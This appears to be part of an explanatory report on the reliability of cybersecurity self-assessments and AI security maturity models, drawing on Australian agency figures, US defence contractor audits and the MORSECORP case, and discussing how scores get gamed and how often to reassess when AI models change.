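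Most Australian ratings still depend on agencies' self-reports. In the latest figures, reported in GovTech Review's *Cybersecurity in federal agencies improving but more work needed* (2026), 92% of agencies achieved "effective" compliance overall in 2024–25. The government plans a pilot to verify that year's results and, according to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*, to counter the "optimism bias" common in self-assessment. Until the pilot's results are available, the 92% is best read as the share of agencies that believe they comply.

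Before winning a contract, American defence contractors had to state that they met, or would meet, 110 security requirements. The defence department's inspector general examined 29 contractors in five audits between 2018 and 2023, summarised in its *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023). Four audits found contractors that didn't enforce strong passwords or a second login factor, and four found contractors that were slow to find or fix known flaws. In all five, the officials in charge of the contracts had no process for checking whether contractors complied.

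The auditors made 116 recommendations. In October 2023, 24 were still open, some after four years. One of the five audits examined the protection of AI data and technology, but only at two contractors.

These results don't show what share of all contractors overstated their security. The inspector general counted how many audits found each weakness, not how many contractors had it, and the samples were small. NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019) says the inspector general selected 26 contractors for the 2019 audit but could evaluate only nine.

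An extreme case shows how wrong a self-assessment can be. In January 2021, the contractor MORSECORP gave itself 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant it hired in 2022 scored it at −142, but JD Supra reports that the company didn't correct its official score until June 2023, nearly a year after the consultant's result. It had failed to carry out 78% of the required measures, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, according to Foley & Lardner (2025). The case is hardly typical, because the government investigated it for more than two years. Still, the company kept reporting the wrong score after it had the correct one, so an outside assessment helps only if somebody has to act on the result.

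Nearly all of this evidence is about ordinary IT security. For AI, Cycode cites surveys in which 90% of organisations claimed to know what AI they were using, while 59% confirmed or suspected that staff were using unapproved AI. Both may be true, since a company that monitors its network well is more likely to find unapproved tools, though Cycode treats the figures as a contradiction. The audits are much better evidence than these surveys. There is little reason to expect AI self-assessments to be more accurate than the ones the audits checked, because companies have less experience of judging AI security and the requirements are newer.

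### Do higher scores mean fewer breaches?

The SANS and Cloud Security Alliance models are too new for anyone to have scored companies with them and then followed those companies for a year. The case for using the models is based on reasoning about good practice, not breach records. The Alliance calls its levels qualitative and says they describe what is commonly seen in practice.

A proper study would have to be large. Suppose one in 10 companies at level 2 has a serious AI incident each year, compared with one in 20 at level 4. A one-year study would need about 430 companies at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If serious incidents were rarer, it would need more companies.

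The results would also be hard to interpret. A company that monitors its models carefully will notice incidents that a careless company misses, so the better programme could report more of them. Large companies can afford higher levels but also attract more attackers. If companies scored themselves, some that claimed level 4 wouldn't meet its requirements.

Researchers could avoid part of this problem by counting failures that are visible from outside. For example, independent assessors could score several hundred companies, and a separate team could scan the internet for AI endpoints that those companies had left open. The companies' own monitoring wouldn't affect the count. The scan would cover only one kind of failure, but if companies at higher configuration levels didn't have fewer open endpoints, that would be evidence against the maturity model.

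In the meantime, a company can justify many of the practices individually. The insurer doesn't need a study of breaches to know that a password keeps strangers away from an endpoint, or that a hash check detects an altered file. It has much less reason to believe that moving its whole programme from 3 to 4 will cut its losses by any particular amount, so it shouldn't put such a figure in a budget request.

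### Objections to scoring

People who have to raise a score will look for the easiest way to do it. The Australian agencies that wrote policies instead of protecting their systems may have been doing that. Cycode describes a related problem with targets. SANS and the Alliance both say that no single level is right for everyone, but by the time a maturity model reaches a steering committee, that advice has often been dropped and level 5 has become the target.

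The best protection is to ask for evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work, such as a test in which the assessor watches the system refuse to load an altered model. A written policy is weaker evidence because a company can produce one in an afternoon. The insurer should also avoid tying bonuses to a level and should show the board the measurements behind each score, such as the number of open critical deviations.

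A team can still lower its measured attack success rate by hiring weaker testers, so an assessor has to read the test plan as well as the result.

Yearly assessments are also too slow for AI. Suppose an assessor scores the summariser in January, and the insurer has to switch models in March because the provider retires the old one. The robustness score still depends on tests of the old model, so if nobody reassesses it until the following January, it will be out of date for ten months. The Alliance considers yearly reassessment reasonable, with quarterly checks on the most important gaps for larger or riskier programmes. Even quarterly checks could leave a changed model unexamined for up to three months.

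Cycode suggests keeping the yearly score if auditors want one but refreshing the evidence continuously. The insurer could also let individual scores expire. When the summariser's model changes, its scores for robustness testing and drift monitoring would lapse until staff had repeated the attacks and recorded a new baseline. Staff would also confirm the new model's identity and settings. The other eight scores would stay the same, so the insurer wouldn't need to repeat the whole assessment after every provider release.

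Some people distrust maturity models because they create work for people who sell assessments. Cycode quotes Rock Lambros, who is "allergic to maturity models that exist to sell the next assessment". The worry is reasonable, since the SANS questionnaire ends by offering to discuss the results with an adviser who can plan a training path. Cycode's own article recommends collecting better evidence and ends with an advertisement for software that collects it.

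A seller can still give good advice, and both SANS and the Alliance discourage customers from assuming that they need the highest level. The insurer can also buy less by scoring itself with the free questionnaire and published requirements, then paying an outsider to check only the scores that customers or regulators rely on, such as those for the claims model. The insurer should avoid hiring an assessor who also sells the repairs, because that assessor earns more by finding more gaps.

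Cycode also argues that three levels with a named record behind every claim would be better than five levels that companies can't support with evidence. Fewer levels would leave less room for argument, but merging levels 3 and 4 would hide whether a company's software enforces its integrity checks or staff can still skip them.
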